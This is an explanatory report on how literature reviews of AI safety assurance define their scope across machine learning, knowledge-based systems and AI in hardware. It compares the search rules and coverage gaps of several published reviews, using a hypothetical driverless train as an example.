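# Which AI system types safety assurance reviews should cover: machine learning in software, knowledge-based systems and AI in hardware

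## What is a safety assurance review, and which kinds of AI could it cover?

A safety assurance review is a literature review that gathers and judges published methods for assuring the safety of AI systems. Engineers, regulators and writers of standards use such reviews to learn which methods exist and how good the evidence for them is before trying one on a train or aircraft. Reviewers have to decide early on what counts as AI. Some cover only machine learning that runs as software. Others say they also cover systems that reason from written rules and AI built into the circuits of a chip. A method that works for one of these can be useless for another, so this decision affects whether the review can help someone working on a particular system.

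### Safety-critical systems, safety cases and certificates

A system is safety-critical if its failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. Feakins, Habli and Morgan adopt this definition in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) and note that the most capable general-purpose AI models meet it only in some deployments. The same is true of simpler software. An image classifier is not safety-critical when it sorts holiday photographs, but it is when a train relies on it to detect people on the track.

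Safety assurance means the activities over a system's life that produce justified confidence that it meets its safety requirements. Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues (2022) reached roughly this definition in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* by combining two earlier definitions, both about confidence, with a principle from several industrial standards. The principle is that engineers must build the safety argument and keep it up to date for as long as the system exists, so passing a final test is not enough. Feakins and colleagues use aircraft as an example. Manufacturers do run tests, for instance to see what a bird strike does to a propeller, but an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development.

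The document that sets all this out is the safety case. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries that now write them include railways, carmakers and medical device makers.

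Certification is a separate step, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes as written assurance from an independent body that a product or system meets specific requirements. Those requirements usually come from standards such as IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, and DO-178C, the main one for airborne software. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) explains why such standards fit learned software badly. DO-178C, for example, requires tests that exercise the conditions behind each decision in the code. A developer can do that for braking logic with a dozen written conditions, but a neural network's code contains few such decisions because its behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values. Specifying that behaviour means accounting for the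 data and the training as well.

### How a literature review differs from the assessment of a product

The word "review" can mean a literature review, which compares assurance methods, or an authority's examination of one product. For product examinations, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific that they ask an applicant what task the system supports and what nobody should use it for, how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal conditions, and how the operator will notice if performance degrades in service. Only the people responsible for that product can answer, and a bad answer can stop it from flying. From a literature review, a developer can learn only that a method exists, what it does and how far others have tried it.

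A systematic literature review follows a fixed procedure so that other people can repeat the search and check the result. Silva Neto and colleagues first chose their search terms and databases, then ran the search on 26 August 2022 and removed duplicates, which left 5,090 publications. They used titles, abstracts and keywords to discard 4,112 as irrelevant and selected 329 that seemed to deal directly with the safety assurance of AI-based systems. The remaining publications dealt with related subjects, such as AI as a tool for safety analysts. They read the 329 in full against six questions, graded each for its value to the review, and rated 144 as high quality.

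The scope of a review is the rule that determines which AI types, applications and kinds of fault it considers. The search terms apply much of that rule before anyone has read a paper. Tambon and colleagues restricted their search to titles, abstracts and keywords after a search of whole texts returned a thesis on neural network design, which matched because its author had certified on the declaration page that the work was original. Irrelevant results like this are easier to spot than omissions. A reviewer who leaves "expert system" off the list of search terms will find little about expert systems, even if many papers exist, and the results won't show that those papers are missing.

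Assessors and standards writers rely on reviews because they have little settled practice to follow. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reported in 2023 that, after a pilot project on AI, Britain's nuclear and environmental regulators had found "limited established relevant good practice" to use as a benchmark. Research papers might fill this gap, but few certification engineers have time to sift through them. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* calls this literature "vast and fragmented".

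In aviation, the route from survey to rule can be traced fairly closely. EASA commissioned MLEAP, a project on approving machine learning, whose 258-page interim report of May 2023 contained a detailed survey of the state of the art. EASA's *The research objectives and expected outcome* records that the agency had already used preliminary results from the project to add to its own guidance. When it published the final report, EASA (2024) said the findings would also support its rulemaking on AI and its participation in an industry standards group. MLEAP's three technical topics were whether the data are complete and representative, whether a model performs well on inputs outside its training data, and whether it stays stable under disturbance. All three concern machine learning, so an engineer certifying a rule base would have needed other guidance. EASA's draft guidance did not cover symbolic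 AI, another name for knowledge-based systems, until the issue that EASA (2026) released for comment in June.

### Random and systematic faults

Safety engineers sort faults by cause, which helps determine the methods each type of AI needs. In *Failures and Failure Classification*, Lundteigen and Rausand define a failure as an event, such as a valve taking 20 seconds to close when it must close within 15. A fault is the state the valve is in afterwards.

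IEC 61508 defines a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from degradation of the hardware, such as wear. Engineers can estimate the rate of these failures by counting them across many identical parts. The standard defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from a particular cause and can be eliminated only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar. Examples include failures caused by programming errors or by leaving the cover on a gas detector after installation. A systematic fault can go unnoticed for years, and it produces a failure every time the triggering condition occurs until someone corrects it.

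The first definition leaves out some random failures. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Morgan (2018) pointed out that stray radiation can flip a bit in memory, which is a physically random event but not really degradation. The sensible fix is to count any physical failure that happens by chance as random, including flipped bits.

The distinction matters mostly because duplication, the standard defence against random faults, does not protect against a systematic fault that every copy shares. Suppose a train carries two detectors, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing at random during a journey. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million. Now suppose both contain the same systematic fault, which is triggered on one journey in ten thousand and makes them fail together. The train is then a hundred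 times more likely to lose both detectors to the shared fault than to a pair of random failures, and adding more identical detectors would not reduce that risk. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes a redundant detector for driverless freight trains whose benefit comes from statistical independence between its channels. Two copies of one neural network would not provide that independence.

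Systematic failures in machine learning can easily be mistaken for random ones. A neural network that gets one camera image in a thousand wrong appears to fail by chance, but it will normally make the same mistake if it is given the same image again, and so will every copy in the fleet. The fault is systematic, although the images that trigger it arrive at random. Lundteigen and Rausand accept that failures can arguably be called random when their triggering condition occurs at random. That may be adequate for estimating how often a train will miss something, but it is misleading when deciding how to prevent those misses, because replacing the part doesn't remove the fault.

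### Three labels, two questions

Machine learning systems get their behaviour from data, not from rules that people wrote. For example, to build software that tells pedestrians from walls, a programmer collects labelled pictures of both, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network until its answers match the labels.

A knowledge-based system draws conclusions by applying a reasoning procedure to explicitly stated facts, rules or relations. For example, a program might hold a nuclear engineer's rules about which combinations of readings point to which fault, and apply them to the current readings. The system stores its rules separately from the general procedure, which works out which rules apply and chains them together, sometimes reaching a conclusion that nobody had written down. Ordinary software can also contain written rules, but the programmer fixes the steps. *EASA Artificial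 Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a set of slides by Waller from late 2025, places knowledge-based systems beside machine learning as a second branch of AI and adds a third, hybrid AI, for techniques that mix the two. Its examples of hybrid AI include large language models, which many engineers would classify as machine learning.

Hardware-implemented AI uses a circuit to carry out its function, rather than relying only on a program running on a general-purpose processor. An example is a trained network laid out as multipliers and adders on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic circuit an engineer configures after manufacture.

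The three labels classify AI systems in two different ways. "Machine learning" and "knowledge-based" describe how a system gets its behaviour, and "hardware-implemented" describes where that behaviour runs. The network on the FPGA is both machine learning and hardware-implemented AI, so it has no single place in a list of the three labels, but it does in a table with two axes.

| How the behaviour is obtained | Program on a general processor | Dedicated circuit |
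|---|---|---|
| Learned from data | Neural network that advises drivers on changing lanes | Camera neural network on an FPGA |
| Stated as knowledge | Fault diagnosis for nuclear plant operators | Fuzzy-logic chip that evaluates an expert's rules |
| Both | Neural network expressed through fuzzy rules, for an aero-engine | Neuro-fuzzy controller on an FPGA |

The systems in the program column come from a history by Silva Neto and colleagues. Knowledge-based systems came first, in the mid-to-late 1980s, when researchers used them to detect faults in nuclear plants and report them to human operators, who decided what to do. Machine learning became the preferred technique in the early 2000s. The lane-changing network, which learned from video of human drivers, dates from that period, as does Kurd and Kelly's work that led to the aero-engine system. They designed neural networks using fuzzy rules,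 which express degrees such as "rather hot", so that an engineer could inspect what the network did.

The right-hand column is less familiar, but its cells have examples too. Fuzzy-logic chips, which date back to the 1980s, evaluate many expert-written rules in parallel. A neuro-fuzzy controller starts from similar rules and tunes them with data. The border between the columns is sometimes unclear, because many AI accelerator chips still execute a program, and an engineer can configure an FPGA as an ordinary processor and run software on it. A system's column should depend on whether the AI function itself is implemented as a circuit.

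The table makes a statement of scope easier to check. "Machine learning in software" covers exactly one cell. A review that also claims to cover knowledge-based systems and AI in hardware could meet that claim by covering only three of the six cells: learned programs, knowledge-based programs and learned circuits. It would then offer no assurance method for an expert's rules built into a chip. A combination left without a method is a coverage gap.

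### A driverless train

Most products contain more than one kind of component. A driverless regional train, for example, might have an obstacle detector in three parts. A neural network on an FPGA uses camera images to identify what is on the track ahead and estimate its distance. A rule base on an ordinary processor uses this output, the train's speed and the state of the rails to choose whether to carry on, slow down, brake normally or make an emergency stop. Conventional brake-control software, whose every step engineers wrote and tested, then converts that choice into brake pressure.

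The train is invented, but engineers have worked on similar ones. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes safe.trAIn, a research project to build a safety argument for AI obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) describes one component from that project, a network that marks which parts of a camera image are track. A train needs this because an object matters only if it is on the train's own path. A Thales case study of a train during shunting separates seeing from deciding, as the invented train does. According to *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023), an AI-based system perceives and a deterministic steering system decides how to move. In the simulation in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), the steering controller recalculates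 the permitted travel distance after every detection, so a wrong detection can lead directly to a wrong distance.

In the table, the camera network belongs under learned behaviour in a dedicated circuit, and the rule base under stated knowledge in a program. The brake control has no cell because it is not AI, but an assessor cannot leave it out for that reason. Adelard, a consultancy that wrote two reports on AI for Britain's nuclear regulator, argues that nobody can fully understand the risks of AI by analysing algorithms in isolation from the system around them. On this train, correct detection and a correct decision do not help if the brakes respond too late. A review confined to machine learning in software would cover neither AI component as built, though it might still help with the network's training, which was done in software before anyone configured the chip.

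## How have published reviews drawn the boundary?

Two large reviews from 2022 differ in their stated scope. Tambon and colleagues, who had released a preprint in 2021, gathered work on machine learning in software. Silva Neto and colleagues said they went further and also covered knowledge-based systems and AI in hardware. Both teams described their search rules in detail, so a reader can compare those rules with each review's stated scope.

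### Machine learning with an emphasis on transport

Tambon and colleagues asked how to certify safety-critical systems that contain machine learning. The industrial partners in the project that funded them were Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier, which probably explains their interest in aircraft. They say they concentrated on transport partly to narrow their search. Searching for "certification" alone returned irrelevant results, such as a paper about predicting educational certificates. Variants of the word also brought up two large groups of papers, one medical and one about transport. They wanted the transport group, so they added the terms "automotive", "driv*", "pilot", "aerospace" and "avionic". They also argue that most certification processes for safety-critical software come from transport.

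These terms do not quite match the stated emphasis, because none refers to railways or ships. The asterisk in "driv*" stands for any ending, so the term would match an abstract about a driverless train and might also match one about a "data-driven" method in a chemical plant. None of the five terms would match an abstract about automatic train operation.

For the AI itself, the team searched for "machine learning", "deep learning", "neural network", "reinforcement learning", "supervised" and "unsupervised". They added "black box" because people often describe deep neural networks that way. They define machine learning as any algorithm that learns its function from the information it receives, which excludes rule bases written by engineers. Their list of exclusions does not include knowledge-based systems, presumably because the title already excluded them.

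The team accepted that hardware can cause errors in machine learning applications, but excluded it because the root cause of such an error is "not necessarily the ML system itself". They excluded security and privacy on similar grounds, since every kind of system faces security threats. Both exclusions limit the review to problems specific to machine learning. The team also rejected papers that only improve a measure such as accuracy, with no guarantee of safety, and techniques that could not apply to transport.

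Strictly, the hardware rule excludes errors that come from hardware failures, however engineers build the AI. A study of why the camera network on the train's FPGA mistakes shadows for people would qualify, even though the network is a circuit, but a study of what happens when radiation flips one of its stored bits would not. Silva Neto and colleagues describe the scope as "software-implemented machine learning", which is a little stricter than the rule, although Tambon and colleagues do call their subject machine learning software systems. The network's mistakes may be harder to separate from the chip's failures when the network is itself a circuit.

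The team searched seven databases for papers from January 2015 to September 2020, a period they thought would show recent progress while keeping the number of papers manageable. The search returned 13,464 results, including 11,912 from Google Scholar, which cannot restrict a search to abstracts. Removing duplicates and obvious mismatches left 1,463 papers. Two team members judged each one independently, mainly from its title and abstract. They agreed to reject 1,000 and accept 163, then met to discuss the other 300 and accepted 86 of them. Full reading and a quality check reduced these 249 papers to 213. The team then added four papers that the selected ones had cited repeatedly, for a total of 217.

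The quality check contains another part of the scope rule. The reviewers scored whether researchers had tried a general method on a transport system, but they averaged that score with one for whether the method could help certification. A method with full marks for certification and none for transport would therefore still reach the minimum. This fits the datasets in the selected papers, which are most often general image collections, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST, although driving scenes are also common. Researchers may not have tested every method in this review on a vehicle, or even on pictures taken from one.

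### Any kind of AI, but no preprints

Silva Neto and colleagues examined 15 earlier reviews to justify a new one. Four covered only self-driving road vehicles and another covered only ships. Silva Neto and colleagues thought such limits could cause a review to miss general-purpose research. They raised three objections to the review by Tambon and colleagues: it considered only machine learning implemented in software, it used narrower search terms and limited them to transport, and it grouped future research under six topics, whereas they found 15.

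The sentence about software is misworded. It states that "only other types and implementations of AI are explored in the present SLR" (systematic literature review), and gives knowledge-based systems and hardware-implemented AI as examples. Read literally, this means that the authors left out machine learning in software, but they clearly included it, since more than half of the papers they rated as high quality concern artificial neural networks. They probably meant that they covered other types too.

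Their search selected papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained two safety assurance terms and an AI term, but no term from a list of unrelated fields. One safety term had to name an activity or product, such as "hazard analysis" or "safety case", and the other a systematic procedure, such as "method" or "framework". For example, an abstract that proposed a framework for the hazard analysis of a neural network would qualify.

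The team built the list of unrelated terms to keep out papers on drug research, disaster prediction, stock market analysis, and workplace and public health. The rule excluded any paper containing a listed term, however well the paper matched the other criteria. This could exclude relevant papers too, because "stock" and "asset" are on the list, and railway engineers call their trains rolling stock and their equipment assets. As the article describes the rule, it would have excluded an abstract on the safety assurance of AI for rolling stock before anyone read it.

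Any term from any of six groups satisfied the AI part of the search: general AI, machine learning, adaptive systems, Industry 4.0 (the networking and automation of industrial equipment), data science, and knowledge-based systems. Each group contained general names for its field and, where relevant, the names of particular techniques and algorithms. The separate group for knowledge-based systems is the clearest difference from the search by Tambon and colleagues, which had no term that would reliably find an expert system.

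The search rule had no group of terms for AI implemented in hardware. A paper about a neural network on an FPGA could still qualify, because "neural network" satisfied the AI part of the rule. But the rule would have missed a paper by chip designers that discussed bit flips in an AI accelerator and never mentioned safety, risk or hazard analysis. The authors' claim to cover hardware therefore means only that they did not exclude such work. They report finding no meaningful research on safety-critical AI in programmable logic.

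The team searched ACM, Engineering Village, Scopus, Web of Science and Wiley, but not ScienceDirect or SpringerLink, because they judged that the other databases already contained the relevant material. They set no start date, and the oldest relevant publication they found is from 1986. The open start date matters most for knowledge-based systems, which were the main subject of research on AI and safety until the early 2000s. Tambon and colleagues started their search at 2015, so they would have missed all of that early work even if they had included the term "expert system".

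Silva Neto and colleagues also excluded preprints because of concerns about quality. Tambon and colleagues accepted them, and their selection includes a 2019 preprint by Amini and colleagues on estimating a neural network's uncertainty. Excluding preprints keeps out work that no referee has checked, but it also delays a review's coverage of the newest methods. The delay is a bigger problem in machine learning than in most fields because researchers there usually release a preprint first.

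When the team discarded irrelevant papers, their 5,090 publications shrank to 978. The 329 that they went on to read in full did not come from a further round of filtering. In a single pass through titles, abstracts and keywords, they gave each of the 978 at least one of five labels:

| Subject of the publication | Number |
|---|---|
| AI as an offline aid to safety assurance | 414 |
| AI in safety-critical functions, with no evidence of a safety assessment | 487 |
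| Safety assurance of AI in safety-critical functions | 329 |
| Background on AI in Industry 4.0 | 32 |
| AI in security functions that could affect safety | 29 |

The counts add up to more than 978 because a publication could have several labels. When the team was unsure from an abstract, they added the safety assurance label so that somebody would read the full text. Of the 329 publications with that label, 161 also had another, and 73 of those 161 contributed little to the subject when read in full. The figure of 329 is therefore a generous count of research on safety assurance. The first author led each step and discussed the results with other researchers, which is a less strict check than the two independent judgements Tambon and colleagues required.

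### One technique, or a group of industries

Some reviews cover a much smaller range of AI. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) covers only neural networks in software that controls safety-critical equipment. Zhang and Li chose this scope because engineers regarded neural networks as the most viable way to control very complex systems, and because accidents involving self-driving cars had drawn attention to the risks. Their other reasons were that several earlier reviews covered only aerospace or only cars, and that none had followed a systematic procedure. They selected 83 papers published between 2011 and 2018 from 950 in six digital libraries and others that they found through references.

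The review's definition of a modern neural network covers every multilayer design since the 1980s, but its search terms for AI were narrower: "deep learning", "deep neural networks", "autonomous decision" and "autonomous agent". The search would have missed an abstract about a small neural network controlling a pump if it didn't mention depth or autonomy, though the reviewers could still have found the paper through another paper's references. The search could also have returned an abstract about an autonomous agent that followed written rules, which the reviewers would have had to reject by hand.

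The narrow scope let Zhang and Li make a more demanding comparison. They checked the literature against nine properties relevant to the goals of the software part of IEC 61508, across four phases of the safety lifecycle. None of the 83 papers focused on defence against common cause failure, in which a shared fault could, for example, disable both detectors on a train at once.

The reviews' end dates became outdated sooner than their choice of technique. Tambon and colleagues pointed out that Zhang and Li's review stopped at 2018, while most of the papers in their own came from 2019 and 2020. They also noted that the earlier review did not consider methods for estimating a network's uncertainty or recognising unfamiliar inputs. Silva Neto and colleagues made the same complaint about dates, which now applies to their own review because their search ended in August 2022, three months before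 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* might be more useful to an engineer who starts from an industry. It covers robots, factory and farm machinery, cars, railways, aircraft and spacecraft. Its stated motivation is that different groups had split up the research by use, type of AI and phase of development. Many of these industries use IEC 61508 or standards derived from it, so it can serve as a common reference, although aviation has its own standards. The survey covers five families of AI: neural networks, probabilistic models such as Bayesian networks, symbolic methods, methods that classify by similarity, and optimisation algorithms.

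The symbolic family only partly overlaps with knowledge-based systems. It includes written rules and fuzzy logic, but also decision trees and random forests (large collections of decision trees), which usually learn from data. One of the survey's examples is a random forest that learns safe operating rules for detecting vehicle collisions. This is machine learning as this report uses the term, because the system's behaviour comes from data. "Symbolic AI" in a statement of scope can therefore cover more than rules written by experts.

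This boundary depends on neither learning nor a recent starting date, so the survey can include a railway signalling system from the 1980s. In that system, an optimisation program proposed results and a separate checker, called a safety bag, made sure they were safe. Engineers certified the checker and did not need to put the optimisation program through the full process. The system reached the highest of the four integrity levels in IEC 61508. Tambon and colleagues would have missed it because of both its technique and its date.

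The survey also discusses the hardware that runs AI, including graphics processors, FPGAs and specialised accelerators, and ways to manage its random errors. It treats this hardware as a platform beneath the AI component. This suits a network that runs as a program on a graphics processor better than one built as a circuit, where the component and the platform are the same thing.

### Recent boundaries

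Several works from 2025 and 2026 define their scope by the kind of problem as much as by the kind of AI. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) concerns automated driving. Safety of the intended functionality is the car industry's term for avoiding hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, as when a car's perception software meets conditions that were missing from its training data. The review's scope therefore depends on the application and the kind of hazard rather than the technique, because a written rule that overlooks a case can create the same hazard as a learned model. Hazards from a failed memory chip are outside this scope because the chip has malfunctioned.

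*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) uses a broader rule, admitting studies of AI in almost any form, from deep learning and large language models to "algorithmic systems" and software with AI built in. Each study must also address robustness or a related concern, such as reliability, safety or fault tolerance. The reviewers rejected studies that merely used AI as a tool for tasks such as diagnosis or forecasting, because those do not examine the AI itself. They settled 109 disagreements by consensus and selected 606 studies for full reading.

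The phrase "algorithmic systems" is broad enough to include the train's rule base, but another criterion excludes studies outside "the AI/ML domain", so a reviewer who equated AI with machine learning might still reject it. The list of systems does not name AI in hardware, but a paper on how a neural network tolerates hardware faults could qualify under fault tolerance, because this boundary depends mainly on the property studied.

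Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present AMLAS, a method for building a safety case, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They argue that machine learning needs its own method because steps such as collecting data and choosing a model have no equivalent in traditional software development. The paper is not a literature review, but an engineer choosing guidance has to check its scope just as they would a review's.

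The article focuses mainly on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before it enters service, although the title suggests a method for machine learning in general. According to a footnote, the work mainly concerns traditional components, such as image classifiers, and not generative models such as large language models. The article therefore draws its boundary by technique. For the train, the six stages would suit the camera network but offer little for the rule base. The FPGA would come up in the last stage, when the engineers check whether the network still meets the train's safety requirements after deployment.

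The table compares these scopes. Its last column names whatever does most to decide which work gets in.

| Work | AI types | Hardware | Period | Main basis of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Li | Neural networks | Outside a scope limited to control software | 2011 to 2018 | Technique, application and date |
| Tambon and colleagues | Machine learning | Excluded as a source of error | January 2015 to September 2020 | Technique, application and date |
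| Silva Neto and colleagues | Any, including knowledge-based systems | Claimed, but with no group of search terms | Up to 26 August 2022 | Date and formal publication |
| *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* | Five families, including symbolic methods | Included as the platform that runs the AI | Published in 2023 | Application |
| *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* | Not the deciding factor | Malfunctions fall outside | Published in 2025 | Application and kind of hazard |
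| Paterson and colleagues (a method) | Mainly offline supervised learning | Arises at deployment | Published in 2025 | Technique |
| *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* | AI and algorithmic systems in general | Not named among the systems | Published in 2026 | Property studied |

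## Does a broader stated scope lead to broader coverage?

Silva Neto and colleagues accepted papers on any kind of AI, but more than half of the papers they rated as high quality deal specifically with neural networks or deep learning (neural networks with many layers). The broader scope added a small amount of work on other techniques and, by their own account, nothing meaningful on AI in programmable logic, the family of configurable chips that includes FPGAs. The shortage of papers on knowledge-based systems is more informative than the gap on hardware, because the team searched for knowledge-based systems by name but used no search terms for hardware. The hardware gap is therefore weak evidence that no such research exists.

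### What the high-quality papers studied

The team recorded which AI techniques each paper considered and sorted the answers into 12 groups. Their article gives these shares for the 144 high-quality papers:

| Group | Share of the 144 papers |
|---|---|
| Neural networks | More than 50% |
| Machine learning in general | More than 35% |
| Deep learning | More than 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | More than 18% |
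| Knowledge-based probabilistic models | About 9% |
| Supervised learning | More than 8% |
| No explicit mention of AI | 3.5% |

A paper could belong to several groups, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Counting each paper once, the team found 78 (54.2%) specifically on neural networks or deep learning. Including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, raises the total to 89 (61.8%). Interest in both was still growing when the search ended. Neural networks overtook machine learning in general as the main subject in 2020. Reinforcement learning's share of the high-quality papers rose from less than 6% in 2019 to more than 38% in the first eight months of 2022.

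Papers that discuss AI in general might also help someone with a rule base. The team counted 65 papers on either AI in general or machine learning in general. More than 35% of the 144 papers, or at least 51, fall under machine learning in general, so at most 14 of the 65 fall only under AI in general. Most of the general advice seems to have been written for systems that learn from data, and an engineer responsible for the driverless train's rule base would have to work out which parts still apply.

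The shares also depend on how the team defined quality. They graded papers from 0 to 6, counted 4 or more as high, and based the grade partly on how much a paper contributed to the aims of their review. A careful paper on an unusual technique could have received a low grade because it was relevant to few systems. The grading did remove a lot of off-topic material. Of all 329 papers, 20.1% never mention AI explicitly, compared with 3.5% of the high-quality ones.

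Silva Neto and colleagues were uneasy about this concentration. They pointed out that most research effort was going into opaque models that are hard to explain, while work on simpler models remained scarce. Their example is the decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of tests that a person can follow. They name only two high-quality efforts explicitly concerned with developing safety-critical AI with decision trees, by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues and by Groza and colleagues. This count must be strict, because their article also describes a model by Nahata and colleagues that uses decision trees and random forests to predict collision risk for self-driving vehicles. A looser count would still mostly add work on machine learning.

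### Rules without a row

The group whose name is closest to knowledge-based systems is "knowledge-based probabilistic models", with about 13 of the 144 papers. It includes Bayesian methods, Kalman filters, particle filters and Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of combining evidence from several sources while allowing for ignorance. The best-known Bayesian method is the Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached, which updates its estimates as evidence arrives. A Bayesian network is a knowledge-based system in the sense used so far if experts supply the causes and probabilities, but it is machine learning if a program learns them from data.

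The filters are less obviously AI. A Kalman filter repeatedly combines a prediction, such as where a train should be given its last known speed, with a noisy measurement of where it is. A particle filter does a similar job by keeping many guesses and favouring those that match the measurements. Engineers have used such filters for decades, and many would call them estimation or signal processing rather than AI. The 9% figure may therefore include papers that few readers would look for in a review of AI, and another team could reasonably have reached a lower one.

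Rule-based systems have no group of their own. The only other group for older techniques covers search, game theory and evolutionary algorithms. Readers have to go through the text to find work on written rules, which it mentions in the papers by Groza and colleagues and by Musau and colleagues. Groza and colleagues built a tool to help eye specialists diagnose two diseases of the retina. Three learned classifiers examine the image, and a rule-based system holding reference data about the retina resolves disagreements between them. The published shares don't show how many similar papers there were, or which group the team put them in.

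The review also includes written rules in a role that the team did not count as AI. In a safety envelope, a conventional component restricts an AI component's output to responses that engineers already know to be safe. Machin and colleagues, for example, turned safety requirements into logical rules for a monitor on a mobile robot that works alongside people. This only partly worked. The robot could not observe everything the rules needed, and violations still occurred in physical tests. Such a monitor could be classed as a small knowledge-based system, but Silva Neto and colleagues treated it as the protection around the AI and noted that the paper does not specify whether the robot used AI. Their review therefore includes more work on rules than its technique groups suggest, but most of that work may concern rules that guard a learned component.

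The open start date brought in older research on expert systems, and the team's history of the field cites ten such papers from 1986 to 1997. In one, the expert system constructs fault trees, which are diagrams of how smaller failures combine to cause a large one. But the earliest paper the team labelled as safety assurance of AI dates from 1994, and they found none from 1995 to 2002. Most of the early authors used expert systems to help operators or safety analysts. In the papers this search returned, they rarely asked how to show that the expert system itself was safe.

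This is fairly good evidence of a real shortage, because the search did return papers about knowledge-based systems and few of them were about assurance. The evidence is weaker, though, because the search excluded papers containing certain words, including "drug" and "pregnancy". Medicine is an obvious place to look for systems built on expert rules, and a paper on the safety assurance of an expert system that checks prescriptions would probably have contained one of those words.

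### An empty result or an unsearched area

An empty result is evidence that research is missing only if the search would probably have found any that existed. Suppose ten relevant papers exist and a search has an even chance of finding each one independently. It will miss all ten about once in a thousand tries, so a reader who sees no results can reasonably conclude that fewer than ten exist. If the chance is only one in twenty, the search will miss all ten about 60% of the time, so a reader learns very little from the lack of results.

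Silva Neto and colleagues reported "no meaningful efforts" on AI in programmable logic in the literature they reviewed. They did not define "meaningful", so they may have seen some work and thought little of it. They collected 11 research topics from other people's papers and added four, including this one, partly from their own experience. Of the 329 papers, 271 discussed future work, and apparently none proposed this subject. Nobody may have been interested, or those who were may have published kinds of papers that the team did not collect.

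There may have been nothing to find. Members of the team had published a method for analysing the safety of programmable logic in 2018, so they would probably have recognised a major paper on AI in such chips. They also cited McDermid and colleagues, who argue that random hardware faults are among the problems that established safety practice can help with most. An engineer who agreed might apply that practice to the chip and see no reason to write a paper about AI.

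The search terms may also explain this. Of the 15 phrases that could satisfy the rule for a safety activity or product, 12 combine "safety", "risk" or "hazard" with a word such as "analysis" or "assessment", and the other three are "safety case", "assurance case" and "assurance pattern". None refers to fault tolerance or to physical failures such as bit flips.

A 2017 paper by Li and colleagues is a useful test because it is about how errors spread through neural network accelerators, chips designed to run such networks. That topic includes an AI term but none of the 15 safety phrases, so the search could have found the paper only if its abstract or keywords contained one of those phrases. The paper is not among the 165 works that Silva Neto and colleagues cite. This is consistent with the search having missed it but doesn't prove it, because the team did not cite every paper they read.

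*A Design-flow for implementing, validating and evaluating Machine-learning Classifiers on FPGAs* by Cordes and Fakih (2019) also has an AI term but no safety phrase in its title, since "validating" does not match "safety validation". Yet its record lists it under SafePower, a project on safe and secure systems that combine functions of different criticality. Searching titles for safety phrases can therefore miss work from a safety project.

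Even a later paper from the same group as the review would have failed the search on its title alone. *Design and assurance of safety-critical systems with artificial intelligence in FPGAs* (2023) appeared after the search had ended and covers exactly the subject the team had found missing. Its full title meets two of the three requirements by including "artificial intelligence" and "method". For the third, it contains "assurance" and "safety-critical", but not "safety assurance" or any of the other 14 phrases. Authors on this subject can easily supply a missing phrase in the abstract, and these authors had good reason to, but chip designers writing for other chip designers have less reason to do so.

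Such designers might well describe their work as research on reliability, the probability that equipment works without failure for a given time. A bit flip that changes a network's answer is a reliability problem whether the network sorts photographs or looks for people on a railway track. Silva Neto and colleagues deliberately left the word "reliability" out of their search. They had criticised earlier reviews for including reliability and dependability, a broader idea that covers safety, reliability and availability, because some of the papers found that way have nothing to do with safety. Leaving the word out is a sensible way to keep a search manageable, but much of the relevant hardware work is likely to appear under it.

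The missing papers could also have been among the 487 publications that the team labelled as AI in safety-critical functions with no evidence of a safety assessment. The team read these in full only if they also had the safety assurance label. An article about a fast vehicle controller on an FPGA that doesn't cover how to assess its safety would be in this group. The team could therefore have screened papers on AI hardware and still correctly reported that they found no assurance research on it.

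The search did find some research on random hardware faults. The review describes TensorFI and BinFI, two tools that deliberately corrupt a machine learning program's calculations to see whether it still gives a safe answer. TensorFI's developers assumed that corrupting an operation in the software could represent a fault in either the software or the hardware. But both tools work on software, so they show only that the search could find research on hardware faults when it used software and discussed safety. The search was unlikely to find research on AI built as a circuit, so the lack of results is weak evidence that little such research exists.

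### Why another review found so many Bayesian networks

Different search terms can produce very different impressions of the same field. Wang and Chung (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Safety-critical Systems*, selected 92 works from 3,087 search results and concluded that Bayesian networks and deep neural networks were the most widely used techniques. They counted 35 papers on Bayesian networks, 28 on deep neural networks, 17 on other neural networks, 8 on reinforcement learning, 3 on decision trees and random forests, and 1 survey of machine learning assurance.

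Bayesian networks come first in this list only because Wang and Chung divided neural networks into two groups. Put back together, neural networks account for 45 of the 92 works, which is close to the share in the other review:

| Technique | Wang and Chung, 92 works | Silva Neto and colleagues, 144 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, including deep learning | 49% | 54% |
| The same, with reinforcement learning | 58% | 62% |
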